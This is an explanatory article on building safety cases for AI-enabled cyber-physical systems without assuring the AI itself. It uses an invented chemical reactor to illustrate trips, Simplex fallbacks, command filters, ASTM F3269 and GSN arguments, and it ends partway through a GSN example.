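# Safety cases for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems that do not rely on assurance of the AI component

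## What is a safety case that leaves the AI unassured?

In a cyber-physical system, computers control something physical, such as a chemical plant, the control surfaces of an aircraft, railway signals or a car. Failures of these systems can kill people, so the engineers who build them have to justify, before operation starts, the belief that dangerous failures will be rare enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as security. Designers now want to put learned components, mostly neural networks, into these systems, but nobody can yet justify the behaviour of a large neural network to the standard required in aviation or nuclear power. Many researchers are trying to make the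 network itself safe. Another approach is to leave the network unassured, meaning without the evidence that a safety-critical part would need, and base the safety case on the conventional equipment around it.

In an invented chemical reactor, with illustrative numbers, a heater keeps the contents near 180 °C. Above 220 °C the contents start to decompose, which releases more heat and may burst the vessel. Safety engineers call a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of harm a hazard. Here the hazard is a closed vessel hotter than 220 °C, and 220 °C is the safe limit. A controller adjusts the heater's power from second to second. A separate device, called a trip, has its own temperature sensor and switch, and it cuts the power and opens a cooling valve when the temperature reaches 200 °C. The trip is a safety function because its only purpose is to bring the reactor to a safe state. The owner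 now replaces the controller with a neural network trained to finish each batch sooner and with less energy.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, and the top one for the reactor might be that its contents exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years. Evidence is whatever someone has observed, measured or tested, such as calibration records for the trip's sensor, logs of test trips, or a measurement of how far the temperature climbs after the power goes off. The argument links claims and evidence in steps, each of which derives a parent claim from subclaims or from evidence, and engineers often draw it as a diagram. The reactor's subclaims would be roughly that the trip's sensor registers 200 °C promptly,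 that cutting the heat at that point stops the rise before 220 °C, that the trip works nearly every time the reactor needs it, and that nothing the neural network does can stop the trip from working. None of these subclaims is about how well the network controls the reactor.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists eight steps for traditional critical systems such as flight control, ending with the safety case. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system is to do in it, and search for hazards. They write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, verify the specification and implementation against the requirements, and assemble the case. They may have to repeat steps, because a measure that addresses one hazard can introduce another (a fire-suppression system may itself fail). Hazards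 lie in the environment, so safety is a property of a system in its setting, not of a component. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only in its role within a particular airplane. Designers also try to keep the parts that need the strongest assurance small, simple and separate from everything else, as with the reactor trip.

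### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

The slogan for this approach, "safe use of AI", comes from *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* by Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. They worry that research on AI in safety-critical systems concentrates on assuring the AI itself ("safe AI") when the aim should be a system that uses AI safely. Safe AI is one means to that end. Another is the older practice of putting simple technology between a complicated controller and an accident. Nuclear plants do this with reactor trips, and railways do it with signals that default to "stop" when something breaks.

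Their example is a modern car, whose cameras and image analysis can support adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. They consider only lane assist and collision avoidance to be safety functions. AI in the cruise control makes driving smoother, and if it makes a mistake, collision avoidance deals with the consequences. They would therefore use AI freely for cruise control and build the safety functions with simpler technology. Sensors on the car would follow a cable under the road surface to keep it in its lane, and lidar or radar with rule-based logic would prevent collisions. This approach can require a lot of infrastructure. Although a factory can lay a cable for its delivery carts, no carmaker can lay one under every road.

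Where the approach fits, the AI component can change without affecting the safety argument, because the argument treats it as a black box. Direct assurance of the AI cannot easily allow this. Winther and Fredriksen point out that the AI could even keep learning in operation, which would defeat most attempts to assure it by inspection.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same choice as a spectrum. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers place no trust in the AI component and rely entirely on the conventional parts that check or override it. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective, they seek to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination. Positions along the spectrum differ in how much "credit" the safety case takes for the AI's good behaviour. Taking no credit is demanding, because the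 argument for the reactor must still hold if the network commands full heat at the worst possible moment and does so again the next day. An engineer who takes partial credit might argue instead that the network misbehaves at most a few times a year, and would then need evidence for that figure.

Winther published an early version of the idea for AI in 2006, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace the methods to a more general problem, the use of commercial off-the-shelf software in critical systems. A manufacturer who buys an operating system or a library seldom gets the records that would show how rigorously it was developed. Engineers call such products "software of uncertain pedigree", and they learned to confine what the software could affect and to check its output. The parallel is limited because the vendor of an ordinary program could in principle hand over source code from which a patient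 reader could work out what the program does, while a neural network's weights do not help in the same way.

Bloomfield and Rushby's short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), takes up Winther and Fredriksen's distinction. They observe that the more of a system is AI, the more its developers rely on making the AI trustworthy, although that is the part they can justify least. They concede that for systems that are little more than a wrapper around a language model, external checks will probably involve more AI. Cyber-physical systems are better suited to external checks because they contain plenty of conventional engineering to build on, and their hazards are often physical quantities, such as temperature, that an ordinary instrument can measure.

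### Why the AI is hard to assure directly

Engineers justify conventional safety-critical software largely by understanding it. They can trace each requirement through the specification to the code and explain why the code behaves as it should in every circumstance. They cannot trace a neural network this way. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well on examples, but no strong method guarantees that it will perform as well on similar cases. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but say it is still some way short of the understanding that assurance needs.

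Testing is the remaining option, but the highest levels of safety require failure rates too low for testing to confirm. For commercial airplanes, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, because a modern type makes between a hundred million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, the critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours.

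Suppose that a component runs on test for *n* hours without failing, and that nobody knows anything else about it. One simple way to model this ignorance is to treat every failure rate λ as equally likely beforehand. After the test, the probability density of λ is *n*·e^(−*n*λ). For any given λ the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and averaging this over the density gives

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *n* / (*n* + *t*).

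When *t* = *n* the result is one half, so *n* clean hours give even odds of another *n*, which is the rule that Bloomfield and Rushby use. Even odds of a billion clean hours therefore require a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years (Bloomfield and Rushby say around 115,000). A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. Even odds are also a poor basis for a safety claim. On the same assumptions, 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours requires about three billion clean hours, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05.

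The same problem arises for the reactor. One excursion past the safe limit in 100,000 years is close to one in a billion hours, so no trial run could show that the neural network alone keeps the vessel safe.

Testing can support weaker claims. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur less than once in a thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, or four months. But the tests must sample the conditions of real operation at random and in the right proportions, someone must be able to tell a correct output from a wrong one, and the future must resemble the past. Retraining weakens that last assumption, because a network retrained every month is in effect a new component every month, and the hours logged by the old one count only if someone can argue that they carry over. For conventional software, examining the design gives prior confidence, so a feasible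 amount of testing can support a much stronger claim.

Winther and Fredriksen conclude that anyone who wants to assure the AI itself has to constrain it. The developer can limit the choice to techniques that permit assurance, which makes most machine learning difficult to use. The developer can instead impose rules on training, but then has to find all the rules that matter and show that the trained network obeys them. A third option is to check the AI's output against rules at run time and discard any output that breaks them. Each option gives up some of the capability the owner wanted AI for.

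### What formal verification of neural networks can handle

Mathematical proof could in principle avoid both obstacles, since it can cover infinitely many inputs at once and does not require anyone to understand what the weights mean. A verification tool takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and tries to prove that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*, or to find a counterexample. A common property is local robustness: the network gives the same label to every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. Many tools calculate bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the layer before. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Some methods are complete for common kinds of network, which means that they always reach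 an answer given enough time, but that time can be impractically long.

An annual competition gives a fair picture of the field. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported on thirteen tools, 30 problem sets and 3,618 separate verification problems. Both reports nonetheless say that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The following selection from the 2026 problems shows the range of sizes. It lists problems the organisers set, whether or not any tool solved them.

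| Network in the 2026 competition | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classification of small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | Classification of small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Classification of photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

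Network size alone is a misleading guide to what can be verified. The competition includes only eighteen problems for the largest network in the table, and some of them let only one pixel vary. The vision transformers have just two or three layers because their proposers cut them down to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to prove that a label stays the same when every pixel shifts by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this kind of robustness is beside the point, because a safety engineer wants to know that the network perceives the world accurately, and a robust network can still give the wrong label consistently. In 2025 they judged that guaranteed robustness had not scaled to networks like a self-driving car's object detector. The same year, Winther and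 Fredriksen called formal verification of deep networks with large numbers of parameters "not a practical reality". The 2026 problem sets give little reason to revise either judgment for perception.

The prospects are better for small controllers, though a proof about a network still falls short of a proof about the plant it controls. In the quadrotor problem, a tool must determine whether a controller keeps the vehicle stable, which is close to a real safety property. However, the problem uses another small neural network to approximate the physics of flight, so a proof would hold only for that approximation. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules on counterexamples for this reason, and they accept that verdicts very close to a boundary can still depend on numerical details of how the network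 runs. Anyone who put a competing tool's verdict into a safety case would also have to justify trust in the tool. A competitor loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and earns ten for a right one, and an AI coding assistant largely wrote the tool that placed second in 2026, over two months.

The reactor's network, with a handful of inputs and perhaps a few thousand weights, would be among the smaller entries. Its developers might well prove that it commands no heat whenever the measured temperature is above 195 °C. The result would be useful, but it would not show that the reactor stays below 220 °C, which also depends on the sensor, the heater and the chemistry. A thermostat and a relay can also enforce such a simple rule directly, whatever the network does. Proof is worthwhile mainly for properties that can be stated precisely but are awkward to enforce from outside the network.

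Verification also addresses only part of the problem. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They attribute the accidents to the earlier step of checking that the requirements deal with the hazards, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. They make a similar complaint about "Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 proposal to derive quantitative guarantees from a world model, a formal safety specification and a verifier. By their count, it covers three of the eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall case, all of which would still be needed even if the network were perfectly verified.

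### Functions for which the AI has to be right

Some functions have no obvious place for a conventional safeguard. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, a white paper from two Munich research institutes, take automated emergency braking as their running example. The system senses the road with machine learning, judges the situation and overrides the driver. Missing a cyclist can be fatal, and so can braking hard for an object that is not there, because the braking manoeuvre is itself dangerous. Rueß and Burton require that EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of situations that engineers know to be safe, meaning that emergency braking that starts inside *S* must end inside *S*. Because the AI here is part of the safety function, a safety case that took no credit for it would not address the risk of the system misreading the road.

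They go further and argue that traditional safety engineering rests on assumptions that do not hold for such systems: a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before operation. They propose measuring and reducing uncertainty throughout the system, including the learned parts, until it is acceptable. They say that this kind of engineering is in its infancy and that parts of their account are speculative. The paper is stronger as a description of the problem than as a method for solving it, and the advocates of safe use of AI largely accept the description. Winther and Fredriksen grant that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that a developer who then cannot assure it is stuck. Bloomfield and Rushby say that both perspectives are necessary wherever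 a safeguard itself needs machine perception.

Whether the AI can stay unassured depends more on two physical features that the reactor has and the car lacks than on anything about the AI. A thermometer measures the reactor's hazard directly, and the reactor can reach a safe state at any time, since it harms nobody with the heat off and the cooling on. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no such state, because stopping there is itself a hazard.

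Even where a conventional safeguard exists, it can limit the system's performance. Winther and Fredriksen observe that a monitor that checks the AI's output will discard decisions it cannot recognise as acceptable, including some that are better than anything a conventional algorithm would have chosen. The monitor therefore limits how intelligent the whole system can be. Suppose the reactor's network finds a heating curve that touches 203 °C for a few seconds, does no harm and saves ten minutes a batch. The trip will stop it every time. Moving the trip point closer to 220 °C would give the network more room but leave less margin for a slow sensor or a sticking valve. The engineers have to trade performance against margin, and they cannot use an unassured AI to justify a smaller margin.

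Winther and Fredriksen answer by asking what the AI is for. People usually build a system to make a product or carry passengers, rather than for safety itself, and they want AI because it may do the job better. If the AI handles performance and something else handles safety, the AI's mistakes will tend to trigger the safety function. The owner then has a reliability problem, such as lost batches, delays or annoyed operators. Reliability problems cost money, but they do not require evidence that failures are as rare as one in a billion hours. The owner can learn about them by running the plant, and can return to the old controller if the AI causes too many.

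The answer is sound for the reactor as long as someone tracks how often the trip has to act. Each time the network drives the temperature to 200 °C, it places a demand on the trip, and no trip works every time. A trip that fails once in a thousand demands is good protection against a controller that requires it once in ten years, but with a network that requires it every week, it would fail about once in twenty years.

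## Which architectures limit what the AI can cause?

The reactor's owner can reduce how often the trip has to act by keeping the old controller on standby. The neural network and the old controller both send heater settings to a switch, and a monitor decides once a second which setting reaches the heater. In this invented example, full power heats the contents by 0.5 °C a second. After the power is cut, heat stored in the vessel's walls warms the contents by a further 8 °C if the heater was at full power, and proportionally less if it was at lower power. The monitor hands over to the old controller at 190 °C. Since the old controller aims for 180 °C, it cuts the power at once, and the temperature peaks at 198 °C or below. If the monitor misses the rise, the trip still acts at 200 °C and the temperature peaks at about 208 °C, 12 °C below the safe limit.

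Engineers can arrange such parts in several ways, which differ mainly in what the safety case has to trust.

### An independent safety function beneath the AI

Winther and Fredriksen prefer the layout above wherever a plant already has an independent safety function. They assume that engineers have assured the safety function and that the existing control system triggers it no more often than is acceptable. The upgrade adds the AI and a monitor meant to save batches. The safety case then needs one new argument, that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. They expect little difficulty with this argument because engineers had to make the same one for the existing control system.

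The system stays as safe as it was before the upgrade only while the trip faces about as many demands as it did then. If the monitor's thermometer were faulty, the trip would be exposed to everything the network does. The safety case therefore needs either at least a modest claim about the monitor or a rule that operators disconnect the network after a set number of trips.

The upgrade can also create hazards that the trip's designers never considered. Suppose they sized the cooling for faults of the old controller, which never let a batch get cold. A network that saves energy by running the reactor too cool might let unreacted material build up, and when this material reacted, it could release heat faster than the cooling removes it. Engineers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis, assuming that the heater may do anything at any time.

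### A monitor with a fallback: the Simplex architecture

Many systems have no separate safety function, because the ordinary controller also keeps the system safe. The reactor would be such a system if it had no trip. The monitor and the old controller then have to prevent the accident themselves. Winther and Fredriksen say that the safety case must support three claims: that the monitor will detect that the system has left its defined bounds and hand over before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

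A "safety bag" is an arrangement that keeps a component's failures from putting the whole system in a hazardous state. The best-known version for control systems is the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one and a module that chooses between them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues about upgrading control systems while they run. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" set out the general principle. In a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

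*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or change any item. When it finishes, a simple test checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If the test fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is therefore always correctly sorted, whatever the fast program does.

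Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to check whether a heater setting is correct. Sha proposes a weaker check of whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command takes effect. If a command might lead to instability, the system rejects it. Otherwise the system accepts it, even though it may not be correct. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and specific to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the simpler and long-proven control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can fly it stably.

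A safe state is therefore not always recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint. The recoverable states are a smaller set *R* of admissible states. If the fallback takes over anywhere in *R*, it keeps the system in *R* from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From speed *v* with deceleration *a*, the rover needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres, so a rover 3 metres from a wall has not hit it yet but can no longer stop in time. The reactor at full power is unrecoverable above 212 °C, because the stored heat will add another 8 °C. The monitor's trigger threshold has to be lower still, to allow for delays and measurement errors.

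Sha lists three properties that engineers must then verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed possible. The old controller's good record is limited evidence for the last property. Years of steady operation around 180 °C are little evidence of how well it recovers from 205 °C with the heater at full power, a state it has never been in. Winther and Fredriksen therefore require evidence that the old controller remains safe in its new role, taking over only when the system is approaching an unsafe state. If there is no trip, a single missed handover can burst the vessel.

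Simplex also has practical difficulties, including two described in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019): designing a switching rule that balances safety against performance, and avoiding a sudden jolt when one controller replaces the other. In the classical version, one controller's output has a weight of 1 and the other's has a weight of 0, and a handover swaps them. The paper proposes adjusting the weights dynamically instead. A smoother transition may be worth having, but it complicates the safety case, because evidence that the old controller can rescue the reactor does not show that a 70/30 mix of the old controller and the neural network can.

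Researchers still use Simplex despite these difficulties. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports uses in robotics and reinforcement learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for machines that use large general-purpose models. It adds many methods for testing and verification, but the run-time layer still consists of a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller.

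### A filter on individual commands

A handover removes the network from control, even if only one of its commands was slightly too strong. A filter between the network and the heater can correct that command and leave the network in control. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the general form in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. At each moment, the filter receives the state of the system, *x*, and the desired command from the main controller, *u*_des. It outputs the command that the equipment carries out, *u*_act, which must keep the system safe and, subject to that, should be as close to *u*_des as possible. Most of the time the two commands are identical.

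For the reactor, let *T* be the temperature in °C and *u* the heater's power as a fraction between 0 and 1. Shutting off the heater now would produce a peak of *T* + 8*u*. A filter could keep this peak at or below 195 °C by enforcing

*u* ≤ (195 − *T*) / 8.

At 191 °C the limit is half power, so the heater gets half power if the network commands full power, but still gets 30 per cent if the network commands 30 per cent. At 195 °C the heater gets no power. These figures ignore the half degree that the reactor could gain before the next check, which a real design would subtract. The network can then work close to the temperature limit without repeatedly losing control of the heater. More elaborate filters do the same for many variables at once, often with control barrier functions, which are formulas for how close the system is to leaving its safe set.

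A simpler filter clamps each command to a fixed range, for example with max(0, min(1, *u*)). This protects the heater from out-of-range settings but does not protect the vessel, because full power is within the range and a few minutes of it would take the reactor past 220 °C. A safety filter must therefore account for the current state as well as the command.

The filter also has to predict the plant's behaviour, so the safety case depends on a model of the plant. If deposits on the vessel's walls raise the stored heat from 8 °C to 14 °C at full power, the filter will keep applying the old formula and allow too much heating. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. One remedy they discuss is to include uncertainty explicitly in the model. For the reactor, this would mean using the worst plausible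 figure for stored heat, which would make the process somewhat slower.

### Watching the commands or watching the plant

A monitor can check the network's commands before they reach the heater, or it can measure their effect on the reactor. Winther and Fredriksen favour monitoring the plant when it changes slowly enough for the monitor to detect a command's effect and still intervene at the last possible moment, because this gives the AI the most freedom. Their monitor therefore uses the plant's sensor readings to choose the controller for the next cycle.

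Suppose the network applies full power for two seconds at 187 °C and then switches the heater off, so that the temperature peaks at about 196 °C. A monitor that checks only the temperature allows this burst, because the heater is already off when the reactor reaches 190 °C and the monitor hands over to the old controller, which leaves it off. A monitor that forbids more than half power above 185 °C would block the burst, even though it is harmless. To allow it, the monitor would need a guarantee that the network was about to switch the heater off, and there is no such guarantee.

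Monitoring the plant also catches faults that the AI did not cause. If the heater's relay welds shut, the temperature may keep rising even though the network commands zero power. A monitor that checks only commands will miss this, but one that reads the thermometer will detect the rise and hand over to the old controller. That controller will also command zero power, but the heating will continue because the command goes through the same welded relay. The trip can still stop the heating because it has a separate switch, which is a good reason to keep an independent safety function even when the monitor and fallback seem adequate.

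Waiting can leave too little time to rescue some processes. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against hitting walls, but it will in about 14 milliseconds. Winther and Fredriksen say the key question for any design without an independent safety function is how fast the system changes state.

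Many designs combine both kinds of monitoring. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module monitors both the system's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the system switches to the fallback controller when a command would take it outside the fallback's recoverable region within the next time step. This check gives earlier warning than monitoring the current state alone, and it requires predicting one step ahead rather than judging whether the command is a good one.

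### Hard limits on authority and place

Engineers can sometimes restrict what the AI can do, so that nothing has to detect its mistakes. The reactor's owner could install a smaller heater whose full power only just balances the heat the vessel loses at 210 °C. The vessel would then stay below its safe limit even if the network commanded full power for a week. A mechanical stop on a valve and a speed governor that the AI cannot adjust work the same way. Such restrictions reduce performance, since the smaller heater also slows every batch.

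The safety case for the small heater depends on the vessel's heat losses and on the absence of any other heat source. Both can change without any change to the AI. A maintenance crew might add insulation to save energy, which would raise the temperature at which the losses balance the heater's output. A new recipe might produce a reaction that gives off heat. Limits of this kind also protect only against too much action by the controller. If a process needs active cooling, a cap on the heater does not protect against a controller that fails to open the cooling valve.

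Engineers can also limit where a machine operates. A geofence is a boundary that a vehicle must not cross. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is considered safe if it stays within a specified portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI at the boundary. They say "virtual cages" of this kind could guard many robots. Unlike a small heater, a geofence has to detect and act, so it is a monitor and fallback based on position.

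Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task while that is still possible. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares its route with cars and pedestrians needs sophisticated machine perception to recognise them. Running the bus on a dedicated, isolated track removes that need, so the operator pays for the track but avoids having to make a very difficult safety argument.

The German Aerospace Center took a more drastic approach in ALAADy, a study of unmanned cargo flights at low altitude. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the aircraft flies over unpopulated areas, and if it violates its geofence, the safeguard terminates the flight before it can reach a populated one. The fallback has to protect people on the ground but may sacrifice the aircraft, which is much easier than landing it but makes the fallback unusable for aircraft with passengers. The argument depends on the position measurement,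 the termination system, and an accurate map of where people are.

### The parts and regions of ASTM F3269

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns the monitor-and-fallback idea into a detailed template for aviation, written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It covers run-time assurance, which keeps a system safe with parts that act during operation instead of proving at design time that every component is correct. The standard calls the unassured component the "complex function" and surrounds it with four assured parts.

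The **input manager** checks data before the other assured parts use them. It rejects or flags impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares separate measurements with known physical behaviour. In the reactor, it would flag a reading that jumped 30 °C in a second, because the heater cannot raise the temperature that fast. If the monitor examines the AI's commands, those also pass through the input manager. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the commands went directly to the monitor, and the working group was still discussing whether to reroute them. Nagarajan and colleagues stress that unassured data must not corrupt the monitor. For example, a malformed number from the network might crash the monitor's software.

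The **safety monitor** continuously evaluates the AI's output, the output that finally reaches the system, the behaviour of the whole system, or any combination of these. Only the monitor controls the **switch**, which always connects exactly one source, so the network and the old controller can never both drive the heater. The **recovery function** is the fallback. It may use only assured data, and its output must be ready when it is selected. A design can have several monitors and several recovery functions, but it then needs a fixed way to resolve conflicting recommendations.

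ASTM divides operation into regions. In the nominal region, the system is within the trigger threshold and the AI is in control. In the recovery region, the system is between the trigger threshold and the safe limit, and a recovery function is in control. If the system passes the safe limit, the safeguard has failed. The standard describes four scenarios, all starting in the nominal region. For the reactor without a trip, with a threshold of 190 °C and a limit of 220 °C, they might run as follows.

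| Scenario | What happens in the reactor | What controls the heater |
|---|---|---|
| a | The temperature stays below 190 °C | The neural network |
| b | The temperature reaches 190 °C and then falls again | The old controller, then the network again |
| c | The temperature passes 190 °C and settles at 196 °C, because the reaction is now giving off heat | The old controller, for as long as this lasts |
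| d | The temperature passes 190 °C and goes on to exceed 220 °C | The old controller, which has failed to prevent the hazard |

ASTM counts scenario c as safe operation, even though the batch may be poor. Scenario b can cause trouble if the monitor returns control too soon. If it reinstates the network at 189.9 °C and the network immediately resumes heating, the two controllers would alternate every few seconds, a fault that engineers call chattering. ASTM advises designers to prevent this, and reinstating the network only below 183 °C might be enough for the reactor. The standard also requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch, and advises them to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare.

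It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function, even though it allows the AI to be unassured. A bad design places extra demands on the safeguard, and constant interventions make the AI pointless because the old controller ends up in control most of the time.

### Several layers of defence

Nuclear power plants deal with frequent interventions by adding a layer between the control system and the shutdown system. In the usual sequence Bloomfield and Rushby describe, an operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant strays towards the edge of its safe envelope, a limitation system brings it back while the plant keeps operating. If safety parameters are still violated, a shutdown system initiates a safe shutdown. All three are carefully engineered, but the plant's safety goals depend on the shutdown system alone. The limitation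 system reduces demands on the shutdown system, which is valuable because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

The reactor with its monitor, old controller and trip follows the same pattern. Suppose the network drives the temperature to 190 °C every week, and the monitor and old controller deal with 49 out of 50 such rises. The trip then faces about one demand a year instead of one a week. This success rate is modest enough to verify by testing. If the monitor and old controller dealt with about 150 realistic test rises without a miss, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the pair fails no more than once in 50. A filter on the network's commands could reduce the demands further.

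Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to claim much greater safety by multiplying the layers' failure rates. With two layers that each fail once in 10,000 demands, multiplying gives a joint failure only once in 100 million, but this assumes that the failures are independent. They object that no feasible amount of testing can confirm this independence, and that some situations are hard for every layer. For example, two thermometers in the same pocket of the vessel wall might both read low because of the same deposit. The nuclear sequence therefore gives the shutdown system full responsibility for safety and treats the other layers as additional help.

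A person can be one of the layers. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from the standard in which an autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The pilot is a second fallback that shares little with the first, provided that he or she notices the problem in time to act.

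Layers can also interfere with each other. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose main system correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe, but has to choose a worse one because the first is likely to trigger the more sensitive emergency braking. They conclude that engineers must design the layers together, while preserving the differences between them that the safety argument relies on. The reactor's engineers could train the network with the filter and monitor in place, and penalise it for every handover. If the training works, the owner loses fewer batches, but the safety case does not rely on it.

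## How is the safety argument written down?

Whichever architecture the reactor's owner chooses, people who did not design it have to check the argument that it is safe. A safety case sets out that argument explicitly. Adler and Klaes point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that an auditor checking compliance with a safety standard can inspect every document the standard demands, but the reasons why those documents show that the system is safe stay implicit. This matters little for the simple protective devices that the standard's writers had in mind, but much more for a plant that contains a neural network.

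The two main notations for drawing the argument are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes GSN as the more widely adopted.

### Goal Structuring Notation

GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A GSN diagram has six kinds of element. A goal (rectangle) is a claim worded as a sentence that can be true or false. A solution (circle) refers to evidence such as a test report. A strategy (parallelogram) explains how a group of goals supports the goal above them. Context is information needed to understand a goal or strategy, such as a reference to the plant's drawings.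 An assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a goal's wording or the choice of strategy.

Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then help to support itself. Context and assumptions also apply to everything lower down the same branch, so they appear only once, and nothing lower down may contradict the context. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

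A safety argument often splits a goal by dividing the system, so that "the system is safe" becomes one goal for each subsystem. A goal can also be restated in terms closer to the evidence. In one SCSC example, the goal that a plant meets its requirement for defence in depth is restated as the goal that three independent protection systems can shut the plant down. In SCSC's longer example, the top goal is that a press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular factory. One strategy argues over all the identified operating hazards, and another argues from compliance with the applicable standards. Context elements point to the press's design, its operation and the factory. "Acceptably safe" is not defined at the top because the argument beneath it explains what the term means.

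For the reactor with its trip, an argument in GSN might read as follows.

- G1 (goal): The reactor's contents exceed 220 °C less than once in 100,000 years.
  - C1 (context): The vessel, recipe, heater and trip in the current plant drawings.
  - C2 (context): A hazard analysis that lets the heater do anything at any time.
  - S1 (strategy): Argue over what the trip has to do, how often it has to do it, and what could stop it.
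    - G2 (goal): The trip's sensor registers 200 °C promptly.
      - Sn1 (solution): Calibration records.
    - G3 (goal): Cutting the power and opening the cooling valve at 200 °C keeps the peak below 220 °C.
      - A1 (assumption): The cooling water stays above two bar.
      - Sn2 (solution): Measured temperature rise after a shutdown from full power.
    - G4 (goal): The trip fails on at most a fraction *p* of demands.
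      - Sn3 (solution): Log of test trips and failure data for the parts.
    - G5 (goal): The trip faces at most *d* demands a year.
      - Sn4 (solution): Operating rule that disconnects the network after a set number of trips.
    - G6 (goal): Neither the network nor the monitor can impair the trip.

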